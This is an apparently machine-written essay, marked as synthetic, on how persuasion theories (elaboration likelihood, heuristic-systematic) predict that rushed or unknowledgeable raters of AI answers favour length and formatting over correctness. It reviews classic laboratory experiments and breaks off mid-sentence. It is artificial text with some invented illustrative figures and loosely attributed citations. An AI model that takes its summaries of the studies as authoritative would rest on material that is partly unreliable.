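# Surface Cues and Argument Quality When Raters of AI Answers Have Little Motivation, Time or Knowledge

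## The two theories and the judging task

The elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model are two theories of persuasion from social psychology. Shelly Chaiken published the first statement of the heuristic-systematic model in 1980, and Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model at book length in 1986. According to both theories, people who are willing and able to examine a message judge it mostly by its arguments, while people who lack the interest, time or knowledge to do so rely more on surface cues, such as the speaker's credentials, the number of arguments or the reaction of an audience.

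Psychologists developed the theories using speeches, advertisements and campus policy proposals. People now also commonly compare two answers from AI language models and pick the better one, and their choices are used to rank the models and train new ones. The theories predict that raters who are rushed or indifferent, or who know little about the topic, will give more weight to length, layout and tone, and less to correctness. Showing whether actual raters do this would take more evidence than a preference for long answers.

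### How choices become scores

Two groups do most of this comparing. Companies recruit annotators, and usually pay them, to judge answers according to written guidelines. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one, sometimes also marking how strongly they prefer it. Arena voters are unpaid visitors to a public website. They type a question, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, vote for one or for a tie, and then learn the models' names. "Rater" covers both groups.

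The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every competitor a score s, and the probability that competitor A beats competitor B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When the scores are equal, A wins half the time. With a one-point lead, A wins 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88%.

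In an arena, the competitors are language models. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable and ranks the models by score. A reward model uses the same formula, but the competitors are single answers. It is a neural network that computes a score from a prompt and an answer. Developers train it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, and then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. Neither procedure uses the raters' reasons. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, length will raise the scores, whether they prefer them because the extra text is useful or because it looks thorough.

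### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced many findings but few general rules. An expert speaker, for example, persuaded people more in some experiments, made no difference in others and persuaded them less in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, tried to explain these results with one framework, in which a variable's effect depends on how much the audience thinks about the message. They call this thinking elaboration. People elaborate a message by relating its content to what they already know about the issue and judging whether its arguments are sound. Elaboration ranges from no thought about the content to close examination of every argument.

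How much a person elaborates depends on motivation and ability, and careful scrutiny requires both. People are more motivated when the topic is personally relevant, when they are responsible for the outcome, or when they generally enjoy thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Ability depends on prior knowledge, how comprehensible the message is, and whether anything distracts the reader. Without motivation, people give little thought even to an argument they could follow. A motivated person who cannot follow the argument will examine what they can and may then have to rely on a cue such as the credibility of the source. A conscientious annotator without medical training who compares two answers about drug interactions is in this position, and paying them more would not give them the missing knowledge.

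When motivation and ability are high, people take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and any change of mind comes from the merits of the arguments as they see them. When either is low, people take the peripheral route, where a cue sways them without any examination of the content, either by attaching a good or bad feeling to the position or by permitting a quick inference. According to the model's sixth postulate, these cues become relatively more important as motivation or ability falls, and relatively less important as scrutiny increases.

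Elaboration differs from effort in general. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and picks the option that seems most accurate given what he knows. The other does not know the material or does not care, so he uses rules about exams, such as that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that he should try "b" because he has already marked "c" twice. He may think quite hard, but not about the merits of the options. A rater can do the same, for instance by counting the references in each answer without checking whether they support its claims. Time spent on a comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the rater scrutinized the answers.

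For the study of raters, the most useful claim in the model is that the same feature can work in several ways. It can be a peripheral cue or an argument, which Petty and Cacioppo define broadly as any information that helps a person assess the merits that matter to them. It can also change how much a person thinks, or make that thinking more favourable or unfavourable. Their example is a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in mountain country above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For smokers over fifty who worry about tar, the list may contain real arguments. For teenagers who do not smoke, it may work as a cue, because twenty reasons sound like a lot. The scenery could be a relevant argument for teenage smokers who care about image, and a pleasant cue for older people who do not smoke.

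A numbered list in an AI answer about installing software could likewise work in any of these ways:

- as an argument, because the user has to carry out the steps in order and the list is part of what makes the answer usable;
- as a cue, because a reader who has not followed the steps takes a tidy layout as a sign of competence;
- as an influence on how much the reader thinks, because separate steps are easier to check (a very long list may have the opposite effect and tire the reader);
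- as a bias, because a good first impression leads the reader to interpret a vague step charitably.

Careful readers are not always impartial. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective from relatively biased elaboration. A couple comparing mortgages wants the best loan and does not mind which bank offers it. Parents deciding whether their child is a delinquent have a stake in the answer, and they may put all their thinking into defending the one they prefer.

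### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, started from a trade-off between reliability and effort. Systematic processing, in which a person tries to understand and evaluate the arguments, is reliable but laborious. Heuristic processing applies a simple rule to an easily noticed cue. It takes little effort but produces more mistakes: people accept some conclusions they would have rejected on a careful reading, and reject others they would have accepted. Chaiken expected people to process systematically when accuracy mattered to them, for example when they would have to discuss their opinion later, and heuristically when little depended on the result.

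Heuristics are rules that people learn from experience. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, list "experts know best", "consensus implies correctness" and "argument length equals argument strength". The rule about length applies almost directly to AI answers. A heuristic affects a judgment only if it comes to mind and the person considers it reliable for that judgment. People can apply a heuristic deliberately or without noticing, so a rater who sincerely denies that length made a difference may be wrong.

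Later versions of the theory replaced the weighing of costs with a more exact mechanism, the sufficiency threshold, which is the degree of confidence a person wants to have in a judgment. People prefer to spend as little effort as possible, so they begin with heuristics and stop if these bring their actual confidence up to the threshold. If a gap remains, they go on to systematic processing, if they have the capacity. Two raters who look at the same pair of answers can therefore behave differently. For example, a glance at the length and layout might make each of them 70% sure which answer is better (the figures here are invented). An arena voter who is content with 65% votes at once, while a physician who wants to be 95% sure starts to read. Anything that raises desired confidence or lowers actual confidence widens the gap and leads to more reading.

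Chaiken and her colleagues also described three ways in which the two kinds of processing combine when a person does both. If the cue and the content point the same way, their effects can add up, so that a credible source strengthens a judgment beyond the effect of the strong arguments the reader has examined (the additivity hypothesis). If the content contradicts the cue, systematic processing can weaken or cancel the cue's influence, which Chaiken calls attenuation. If the content is ambiguous, the cue can bias how the person reads it by setting up an expectation about how good the arguments will be. A 1994 experiment with advertisements for a fictitious answering machine, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood summarise, produced all three patterns among motivated readers.

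The model also allows for aims other than accuracy. People with a defence motive want to protect an opinion they already hold, and people with an impression motive want to express views that others will accept. Both can reason at length but selectively. In one experiment, students who wanted to get along with a discussion partner listed as many relevant thoughts as students who wanted to find the correct position, but their thoughts leaned towards the partner's view. An annotator who tries to guess which answer a supervisor would pick might likewise pay close attention, but to the supervisor's preferences rather than the quality of the answers.

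### Where the theories part

Chaiken and Ledgerwood say the theories disagree mainly about whether the two kinds of processing can happen together. In their view, the routes are mutually exclusive in the elaboration likelihood model but can operate at the same time and interact in the heuristic-systematic model. This slightly overstates the separation in the 1986 text on the elaboration likelihood model, where the routes are the extremes of a continuum and cues become only relatively less important as scrutiny rises. Still, the theories lead to different predictions in two situations that raters will face.

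The two theories differ about a careful rater who finds that the better answer is also the longer one. Under the heuristic-systematic model, length can add directly to the rater's preference, beyond what the reading contributed. Under Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, the direct effect of length should shrink as the rater reads more closely. If length still affects careful raters' choices, a proponent of that model would suspect that it serves as an argument or biases their reading. Votes alone will rarely show which explanation is right.

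The theories also differ on what makes people start reading carefully. In the elaboration likelihood model, almost any variable can raise or lower scrutiny, but there is no general rule for when a cue will do so. The heuristic-systematic model's sufficiency threshold provides one: a clash between cue and content lowers confidence, so it should prompt careful reading even in people who do not care much. In 1991 Maheswaran and Chaiken reported that participants with an important task processed the message systematically in every condition, while those with an unimportant task did so only when the message was incongruent with what they had been led to expect. If the same holds for raters, a polished answer with a glaring blunder gets more scrutiny than one with a subtle error, so researchers who plant crude mistakes in test answers could overestimate how carefully people read ordinary ones.

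Some psychologists reject the division into two processes and propose a single one (the "unimodel"). However, the two theories described here share the predictions that matter most for raters.

### From one message to two answers

Neither theory was designed for comparing AI answers. Petty and Cacioppo define persuasion as attitude change that results from exposure to a communication. Chaiken and Ledgerwood argue for a wider scope because people in persuasion experiments use information to make judgments, as they do elsewhere, and they point to work on negotiation and voting. In a mock presidential election that Lau and Redlawsk ran in 2001, participants could open labelled items of information about the candidates on a computer screen. They were more likely to rely on heuristics such as endorsements when the labels scrolled past than when the labels stood still. An election is a choice between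 rivals, so it resembles an arena vote more than judging an essay on exam policy does, though three differences remain.

A rater sees two answers at once, whereas the participant in a classic experiment reads one message. Comparison can make a cue more noticeable. A 400-word message is not obviously long by itself, but it is next to one of 150 words. Comparison can also help scrutiny, since a rater who sees two answers contradict each other can infer that at least one is wrong. Arenas also remove the cue that persuasion researchers studied most, the identity of the source, by keeping the models anonymous until the vote. The remaining cues come from the same text as the content, which makes the two harder to separate.

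A rater also makes a choice instead of forming an attitude. A reader can finish a persuasive essay unmoved, but a rater usually has to pick one answer, and a small cue may be enough to decide it when nothing in the content seems to. Much of the elaboration likelihood model is about what happens later, such as its prediction that attitudes formed through the central route last longer and resist attack better. This matters little for a vote, which the website records at once and the voter may never think about again.

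The remaining difference concerns truth. Petty and Cacioppo hold that attitudes cannot be correct in any absolute sense, and for them an argument's quality is how relevant and convincing it is to a given audience. But AI answers often contain claims that anyone with the right knowledge can check, such as a date or whether a program runs. For such questions, a researcher can measure answer quality without asking the raters, which gives a firmer standard than persuasion research usually had. No such standard exists for a poem or for advice about a quarrel, where quality depends largely on the raters' own criteria.

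### The interaction test

Suppose that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its quality and of a cue such as length or formatting. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(A wins) = σ(a·Δquality + b·Δcue)

where Δquality and Δcue are A's advantages over B, which can be negative. The weight a measures how much quality counts with the rater, and b measures how much the cue counts.

A finding that raters prefer longer or better-formatted answers means that b is greater than zero, which can happen for several reasons other than low scrutiny. The feature may be part of the quality, as with the installation steps. Longer answers may also happen to be more complete or more accurate, in which case a study that does not measure quality will include the effect of the content in its estimate of b. Adding length and formatting to the formula, which arena statisticians call style control,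 removes their share from a ranking but does not show why voters liked them. Even if the feature is a pure cue, a rater with a large b may still be reading closely. For example, a rater with a = 4 and b = 1 picks an answer that looks better by one unit 73% of the time when the two answers are equal in quality, but picks the plainer answer 95% of the time when it is better by one unit.

Both theories predict that as motivation or ability rises, raters give more weight to quality and less to cues. The interaction test checks for this change. The low-elaboration regime is the set of conditions in which motivation or ability is so low that cues outweigh content. In the heuristic-systematic model, cues that agree with the content may still influence careful raters because of additivity, so the decline in the cue weight b should be clearest in pairs where the better answer looks worse.

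For a sound test, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from the votes under study, such as known errors or the verdict of experts who checked the facts. They need pairs of answers in which the surface cue favors the worse answer. They also need to vary raters' motivation or ability themselves, preferably by random assignment. Comparing quick voters with slow ones is a weaker test, since the slow ones may have asked harder questions.

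The test must also rule out raters who are careless but don't rely on cues. Raters who click at random have a small a and a small b, and their votes drift towards an even split. Petty and Cacioppo's trade-off is about relative importance, so the test should measure the ratio of b to a, which should grow as scrutiny falls.

The weights in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for real voters. Careful voters have a = 2 and b = 0.2, while hurried voters have a = 0.4 and b = 1. Every difference between the answers is one unit.

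| Pair of answers | Careful voters who choose A | Hurried voters who choose A |
|---|---|---|
| A is better, B looks better | 86% | 35% |
| A is better and looks better | 90% | 80% |
| Equal quality, A looks better | 55% | 73% |

When quality and appearance favor the same answer, the hurried voters do almost as well as the careful ones, and their votes would look sound to anyone who checked only such pairs. When quality and appearance favor different answers, the sum is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for the careful voters and 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for the hurried voters, so a majority of the hurried voters chooses the worse answer.

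In a mixed electorate, the result for the conflicting pair depends on the share of hurried voters. If half the voters are hurried, A still wins 61% of the votes, but its lead in Bradley–Terry points shrinks from 1.8 to about 0.4. A loses its majority once about 71% of the voters are hurried.

Collecting more votes would not help, because the hurried voters err in the same direction and a larger sample reduces only random error. If voters favour the better answer just 55% of the time, it will still come first once enough of them vote. With 100 votes from the hurried voters, A's share will usually fall within about nine percentage points of 35%, and with 10,000 votes within about one point, so the larger sample only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

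## Laboratory experiments that vary motivation, distraction and knowledge

From the mid-1970s, psychologists ran the kind of experiment needed for the interaction test. They usually wrote a strong and a weak version of a message and paired each with a cue, such as an expert or inexpert author. They randomly assigned participants to conditions that made careful reading more or less likely, then asked them how much they agreed with the message.

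The predicted shift in weight from cues to arguments is an interaction, meaning that the size of an effect differs between groups. Interactions are harder to detect than simple differences between groups, and the samples were small, often about 20 people per condition. In some of the best-known experiments, the averages followed the predicted pattern, but the researchers could not rule out chance.

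### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played a recording to 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The speaker argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. As a cover story, the researchers told the students that the new chancellor wanted policy ideas and that the psychology department was rating the recordings for broadcast quality.

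Half the students learned that the chancellor was considering changes for the following year, which would affect them. The other half learned that the changes would come in ten years. Some students were told that the report came from a class at a local high school, and others that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education under a Princeton professor. The report also had a strong and a weak version. The strong version cited data, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Both versions contained eight arguments and were equally long, and the same man read them all.

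The table gives each group's average attitude toward the exam. The scores are standardized, so zero is roughly the average attitude in the experiment and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

| Message | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
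| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, agreement was about 1.1 units higher with strong arguments than with weak ones, and the prestigious author added about 0.1. When it was ten years away, strong arguments added about 0.3 and the author about 0.7. Both interactions with the exam date were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that large less than 5% of the time, although the interaction for the author only just met this standard.

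The figures cannot show that arguments generally matter more than authors, because the researchers chose how much the arguments differed in strength and how much the authors differed in expertise. On an 11-point scale, students rated the strong arguments 4.4 points above the weak ones, but they rated the commission only 1.1 points more qualified than the high-school class. A more impressive cue might have influenced even the students who faced the exam. The experiment does show that the relative weight of arguments and authors shifted when only the date of the exam changed.

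The students also wrote down as many arguments as they could remember. Those who faced the exam remembered no more than the others, and how much students remembered had almost no relation to how much they agreed. Petty and colleagues concluded that agreement depends on how people evaluate arguments, not on whether they memorize them. So a company that quizzes its annotators on what an answer contained would learn whether they had read it, but little about whether they had evaluated it.

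They gave two reasons why personal relevance should increase scrutiny. People want to be right about things that affect them, and they have usually thought about such things before, so they can assess new claims more easily. Only the motive differed in the exam study, because the students were split at random and one half cannot have known more about exams than the other. An arena voter who asks about a problem at work would often have both the motive and the prior knowledge.

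### Razors and celebrities

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann applied the same design to advertising in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983). They gave 160 students a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for Edge, a fictitious disposable razor. They told some students that they could choose a razor as a thank-you gift and that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. They told the others that they could choose a toothpaste and that Edge was on trial on the East Coast.

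The strong advertisement claimed, among other things, that the Edge razor gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak one claimed that the razor floated in water with a minimum of rust and came in various sizes, shapes and colors. The endorsers were either two popular sports stars or ordinary-looking people from Bakersfield, California.

Students rated the razor from −4 to +4. Among those who expected to choose a razor, strong arguments raised the rating by 3.1 points, about two standard deviations, and celebrities made no reliable difference. Among those who expected to choose a toothpaste, strong arguments raised it by 0.9 points and celebrities by 1.1. Both effects were significant, so the students with little at stake still considered the arguments but gave them less weight, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts for people near the low end of its continuum.

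An anonymous reviewer suggested that the students could not attend to both the endorsers and the arguments. Petty and colleagues replied that students set their own pace, and that those who were to choose a razor recognized and liked the celebrities as much as the others did. The students choosing a razor noticed the celebrities but did not let them affect their opinion of the product. Asking raters whether they noticed an answer's formatting would therefore not show whether it swayed them.

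The celebrities raised students' opinion of the razor but had no detectable effect on how likely students said they were to buy it, while the strong arguments raised both. Voting between two AI answers falls between giving an opinion and saying how likely one is to buy, because the rater has to choose but usually faces no consequences for choosing badly.

In an earlier study with shampoo, Petty and Cacioppo found, contrary to their expectations, that the endorsers' good looks mattered just as much to students who could soon buy the shampoo as to those who could not. They suggested afterwards that the endorsers' hair might have served as evidence that the shampoo worked. This is reasonable, but an explanation found after the fact supports a theory less than a successful prediction does. For the razor, they tested beforehand whether most people considered the endorsers' fame irrelevant to a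 razor's merits. Researchers who want to treat bullet points or headings as pure cues would need a similar check.

*Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* reports an effect closer to that of layout. In two experiments on conversations between two people, the researchers made one speaker more visually prominent. The first experiment varied whether the issue would affect the observers personally, and the second compared observers who already differed in involvement. Highly involved observers followed the arguments whichever speaker stood out. The ratings of less involved observers reflected what the researchers call "top of the head" processing, which prominence could sway. The first experiment is better evidence that involvement was the cause, because it manipulated involvement while the second only measured it.

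### Expecting to discuss or justify an opinion

People may also read carefully because they will have to use or defend their judgment. Chaiken and Ledgerwood recount that Chaiken got the idea for her experiments partly from Shelley Taylor's dissertation, published in 1975. Taylor showed women photographs of three men and gave some of the women false physiological readings that suggested a strong preference for one man. Women who did not expect to meet any of the men rated them in line with the readings. The readings did not affect women who expected to meet one of the men, and there was some evidence that these women studied the photographs longer and more critically.

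In the first of Chaiken's two 1980 experiments, 183 students at the University of Massachusetts (after exclusions) read an interview with a supposed university administrator. He argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should adopt trimesters. Some students expected to discuss the topic they had read about at a later session, and the rest expected to discuss the other topic. The administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates and gave either six arguments or two.

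Students who expected to discuss the topic moved about 1.7 points further toward the administrator's position on a 15-point scale when he gave six arguments instead of two, and about 0.6 points further when he was likable. The other students moved about 0.8 points further with the extra arguments and 1.4 points further when he was likable. These averages fit the theory, but neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. If the two groups had responded alike, chance would have produced differences this large about one time in four.

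Chaiken relied on separate comparisons, in which the number of arguments had a significant effect only on students who expected a discussion, and the communicator's likability had one only on those who did not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one effect can be significant and another not without a reliable difference between them. There was better evidence that the two groups read differently, since students who expected a discussion spent longer on the message and remembered more of its arguments (2.4 against 2.0 on average).

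The second experiment tested cue against content. Eighty students at the University of Toronto read either five arguments for trimesters from an unlikable speaker or one argument from a likable speaker. When the change was planned for 1985, and so mattered little to them, the likable speaker's single argument moved them 4.7 points and the unlikable speaker's five arguments moved them only 2.2. When it was planned for 1981, the five arguments did slightly better, 3.7 against 2.8, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The interaction between the date of the change and the type of message was significant.

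The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone else. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), he asked participants for their thoughts on controversial political issues. Some believed their answers were confidential, and others expected to defend them to a person with liberal, conservative or unknown views. Participants who knew the person's politics shifted their stated opinions toward that person's. Those who expected to defend their answers to someone whose views they didn't know thought about the issues in more complex ways and gave more weight to arguments on both sides.

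In a second paper from the same year, on the perseverance of first impressions, Tetlock gave participants evidence from a criminal case in different orders. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever came first, but those told before reading that they would have to justify it did not. Telling participants only after they had read the evidence did not help, presumably because they had already formed an impression.

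Both results bear on how companies supervise annotators. Reviewing annotators' ratings should encourage them to scrutinize the answers if they know about the review before they read and cannot guess what the reviewer prefers. If they know that the reviewer likes thorough-looking answers, they have the impression motive of the heuristic-systematic model, and more accountability would only strengthen a preference for length.

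### Three arguments or nine

Petty and colleagues pointed out an ambiguity in Chaiken's experiments. She treated the number of arguments as content, but it can also serve as a simple cue, because a reader can see that a message has six arguments without thinking about any of them. Students who expected a discussion might have followed the rule that more arguments make a better case, so the exam study used eight arguments in every version.

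In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave 168 undergraduates either three or nine arguments for a proposal, either all strong or all weak, and varied whether the proposal would affect them. The number of arguments mattered more when the proposal would not affect the students, and the quality mattered more when it would. Petty and colleagues summarize the effect of number by saying that people with little involvement follow the rule "the more the better".

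Involved students tended to agree more when given additional strong arguments and less when given additional weak ones, because they were thinking about each argument. In a smaller pilot study, students with little at stake found a message with three strong and three weak arguments more persuasive than the three strong arguments alone, but involved students did not.

This is the closest laboratory counterpart of a preference for long AI answers, and it gives a more precise prediction than "careless raters like length". Careful raters should also favor a longer answer if the additional points are good. But padding, such as a generic list of precautions after a correct and complete answer, should make careless raters like the answer more and careful raters like it no more, or less. Votes on naturally occurring pairs of answers reflect both good additions and padding, so researchers have to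 separate the two before they can use a length preference to infer how closely people read.

### Distraction

Relevance and accountability change how much people want to think, whereas distraction reduces their ability to think without changing their motivation. In experiments published in 1976, Petty, Wells and Brock had students listen to a recorded message while noting where an X flashed on a screen, and varied how often it flashed. When the X flashed more often, students agreed more with a message whose arguments were easy to refute and less with one whose arguments were hard to refute.

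Before the 1976 experiment, researchers had often found that distraction made people easier to persuade. The experiment shows that this depends on the quality of the arguments. Distraction makes a weak case more persuasive because it interrupts the objections listeners would normally think of, but it also interrupts their reasons to agree with a strong case, making that case less persuasive. Distracted people therefore distinguish less between good and bad arguments, which reduces the weight of quality in the interaction test. The experiment did not include a cue, so it did not test whether distracted listeners rely on one.

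Features of a message can also change how much people think. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment in which rhetorical questions made students think more about a message when the topic had little relevance to them, but disrupted the thinking of students who would otherwise have scrutinized it. An AI answer in a chatty, questioning tone might have opposite effects on bored and absorbed annotators, and averaging across the two groups would hide those effects.

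Their list of influences also includes the number of people responsible for evaluating a message. An arena voter is one of very many, and nobody will trace a poor ranking to any one vote.

### Knowledge and length

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested length itself as a cue. They first gave students two minutes to list their beliefs about preserving the environment and two more to list relevant things they had done. They then divided 120 students by the number of items listed into groups with little knowledge (fewer than four), moderate knowledge and much knowledge (more than six).

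A week or two later, the students read an interview in which a graduate student in biology argued against preservation, using three strong or three weak arguments. The long versions averaged about 160 words and the short ones about half that. The long versions were wordier and more detailed but made essentially the same points, and students in a pretest rated the long and short versions as about equally strong. The added length is therefore unusually similar to padding in an AI answer.

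Among students with little knowledge, long messages moved opinions about 1.5 points further than short ones on a 15-point scale. Among students with a lot of knowledge, length made almost no difference (0.1 points), but strong arguments moved opinions 1.1 points further than weak ones. Students with little knowledge were more persuaded by the weak arguments, but that difference may be due to chance.

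The evidence that the groups really differed is again weaker than the averages suggest. The interaction between knowledge and argument strength narrowly missed significance (p < .07), and the one between knowledge and length clearly missed it (p < .17). Wood and colleagues also measured knowledge instead of assigning it. In pretesting, students who could list more about the topic also found it more involving (a correlation of about 0.5), so the knowledgeable students may have read more carefully because they cared more. The researchers ruled out a general difference in thoughtfulness, since the number of items students listed on an unrelated topic did not predict how far they changed their minds about the environment.

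Across the whole sample, students judged the speaker somewhat more expert when his arguments were long. The averages suggest that this came mainly from the students who knew more about the topic, since those who knew little gave him almost the same rating either way. However, the knowledgeable students' higher ratings of the speaker did not carry over into their opinions on the topic. Raters who score AI answers on several scales might likewise rate a long answer as more authoritative without preferring it.

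Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, presented a new product to readers who differed in how well they could follow its description. Readers who understood little of the description relied more on the source's expertise than those who understood it. A lay annotator comparing two explanations of a tax rule cannot see the source of either, but might treat confident technical language as a substitute for a professional title. This is a conjecture that no experiment in this group tested.

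### When the cue and the content disagree

The most informative comparison for raters is between a better-supported message with a weaker cue and a worse-supported message with a stronger one. Five of these experiments include it. The table shows the differences between the published group averages. A positive figure means that participants agreed more with the better-supported message, and a negative figure means that they agreed more with the worse-supported one because of its stronger cue.

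| Experiment and scale | Careful reading likely | Careful reading unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Exam proposal, Petty and colleagues (standardized) | +0.99 | −0.37 |
| Razor advertisement, Petty and colleagues (−4 to +4) | +3.34 | −0.25 |
| Six or two arguments, Chaiken (15 points) | +1.08 | −0.57 |
| Five or one argument, Chaiken (15 points) | +0.95 | −2.50 |
| Long or short arguments, Wood and colleagues (15 points) | +1.02 | −2.27 |

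The difference changes sign in every row, as both theories predict, but the sizes call for more caution. Among participants unlikely to read carefully, three of the five differences are small, and the one in the exam study could be due to chance. Researchers reported a significant preference for the worse-supported message only in the comparison of five arguments with one. In both of Chaiken's experiments, "better supported" means more arguments, not better ones. Wood and colleagues did not test this particular contrast, and their large figure comes from groups of 8 to 14 students.

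Inattentive raters can put the wrong model on top of an AI ranking only if most of them prefer the worse answer, and a near tie between the answers is not enough. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that such raters give less weight to content than that their preferences reverse.

### When careful readers are still swayed

In all these experiments the researchers made the difference between strong and weak arguments easy to see. Chaiken and Maheswaran, in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), added ambiguous arguments. Participants read a strong, weak or ambiguous description of a new answering machine. It came either from *Consumer Reports*, an independent product-testing magazine, or from a sales pamphlet from the discount chain Kmart. Some participants believed that their opinions would strongly influence the manufacturer, and others believed that their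 opinions would hardly count.

*Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, by Chaiken and Maheswaran, reports that when the task seemed unimportant, only the credibility of the source affected participants' attitudes, even if the arguments were plainly strong or plainly weak. When the task seemed important and the arguments clearly contradicted what the source had led readers to expect, only the arguments affected attitudes. When the task seemed important but the arguments were ambiguous, the source's credibility had an effect again. Participants read carefully, but a credible source led them to think more favorably about the same text. Chaiken and Maheswaran present this as confirmation of the bias their model predicts.

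*The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) describes a related preliminary experiment. College-aged participants were put in a happy or a sad mood and read a message from a highly credible source. When the message's arguments were ambiguous, the source swayed sad participants more than happy ones, and the sad participants' thoughts about the message were biased in its favor. Psychologists generally find that sad people scrutinize messages more closely than happy people, so the cue apparently affected the more careful readers more.

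When two AI answers are both plausible, an annotator's trust in tidy layout can have more effect on the final judgment. Suppose that two annotators compare a tidy answer with a messy one (the figures are invented). One ignores layout and starts with a 50% belief that the tidy answer is better, while the other trusts tidy layouts and starts at 65%. If the evidence in the text favors the tidy answer by 20 to 1, they end at 95% and 97%. If it favors the tidy answer by only 1.2 to 1, they end at 55% and 69%, even though both weigh the text in the same way.

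The 1994 result implies a further gap, because the annotator who trusts tidy layouts will also tend to read vague passages charitably. Evidence of 1.2 to 1 might then look like 2 to 1, which would take this annotator to 79%. This annotator may have read every line and could sincerely give reasons for the choice that are all about the content.

Biased reading also complicates the interaction test. More motivation should reduce the cue's weight when one answer is clearly better, but it may not when the two are close in quality, because raters who read more find only more ambiguous material, which they interpret in line with the cue. If length still affected how well-paid experts judged close pairs, that would not show that they were careless. Researchers should therefore estimate the cue's weight separately for clear and close pairs. For close pairs, giving raters a way to settle the question,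 such as running the code or looking up the claim, might help more than paying them more.

### What the experiments share

Most of these participants were undergraduates at North American universities, and many took part for course credit. They were young, used to reading arguments for a class and probably more alike than annotators or arena voters are, so the sizes of the effects are a poor guide to other groups. The direction of the effects should depend less on the sample, since nothing in either theory is specific to students, though this is only an assumption about other raters.

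Each participant also judged only one version of a message, so no one compared the weak case for the exam with the strong one, or the razor ad featuring celebrities with the one featuring ordinary citizens. The experiments therefore do not show how a side-by-side comparison changes the weight people give to quality and to cues. In the exam study, the students listened to a recording and could not go back. Chaiken and Ledgerwood note that people can scrutinize a written message more freely than a spoken one, so raters may find it easier to check a passage than those students did.

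The choice of arguments is a larger obstacle to transfer. For the exam study, the researchers took their strong arguments from a set that had drawn mainly favorable thoughts in a pretest, and their weak ones from a set that had drawn mainly counterarguments. A strong argument here means one that persuades people when they think about it, so the finding that attentive people prefer strong arguments partly follows from how the arguments were chosen. The informative finding is that inattentive people prefer them less. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) therefore examined Petty and Cacioppo's materials by normative standards as well as by their effects.

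An argument can also be "weak" because the consequence it claims is not very desirable or because that consequence is not very probable. According to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, earlier experiments on the model confounded the two. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, call desirability valence and probability strength. They varied the two separately, along with involvement, and found texts with high-valence arguments more persuasive.

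The weak razor advertisement is mainly low in valence. The razor may really float, but few buyers care, and a reader needs no special knowledge to see this. Errors in AI answers, such as a wrong dose or an invented court ruling, usually concern something the user does want to know but are false. Motivation is enough for a student to dismiss the floating razor but not to spot the wrong dose. The experiments on knowledge are therefore a better guide to such errors than those on personal relevance, although their statistics are weaker.

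Finally, these experiments mainly measured participants' own opinions of an exam, a razor or a policy, whereas a rater judges the answer. Wood and colleagues asked about both. When students rated how valid the message was, those with little knowledge put the strong arguments about 4.1 points above the weak ones on a 15-point scale, nearly the same gap as the 4.5 points among the most knowledgeable. Yet the strong arguments changed the less knowledgeable students' opinions no more than the weak ones did. People who rely on cues to form an opinion may therefore still recognize better arguments when asked to judge them directly, as annotation guidelines often require. But Wood and colleagues suggest that students could spot the strong version from surface signs, because its arguments cited statistics and sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. An AI answer can carry the same signs whether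 or not its claims are true.

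## Meta-analyses, failed replications and rival explanations

The laboratory samples were small, so later researchers checked the pattern with meta-analyses, which put the results of many studies on a common scale and average them. They also repeated old experiments with far more people. Others accepted the results but disputed that two kinds of processing produced them.

### Pooled results

Stiff's dissertation, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, contains an early meta-analysis and argued that Daniel Kahneman's 1973 elastic capacity model explained persuasion better than the elaboration likelihood model. In Kahneman's model, attention is limited, but the supply grows with the demands of the task. A reader who makes more effort may then be able to attend to arguments and cues at once, so closer reading need not reduce the influence of the source.

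In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (1989), Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly pooled the experiments on involvement and concluded that psychologists had used the word for three different things:

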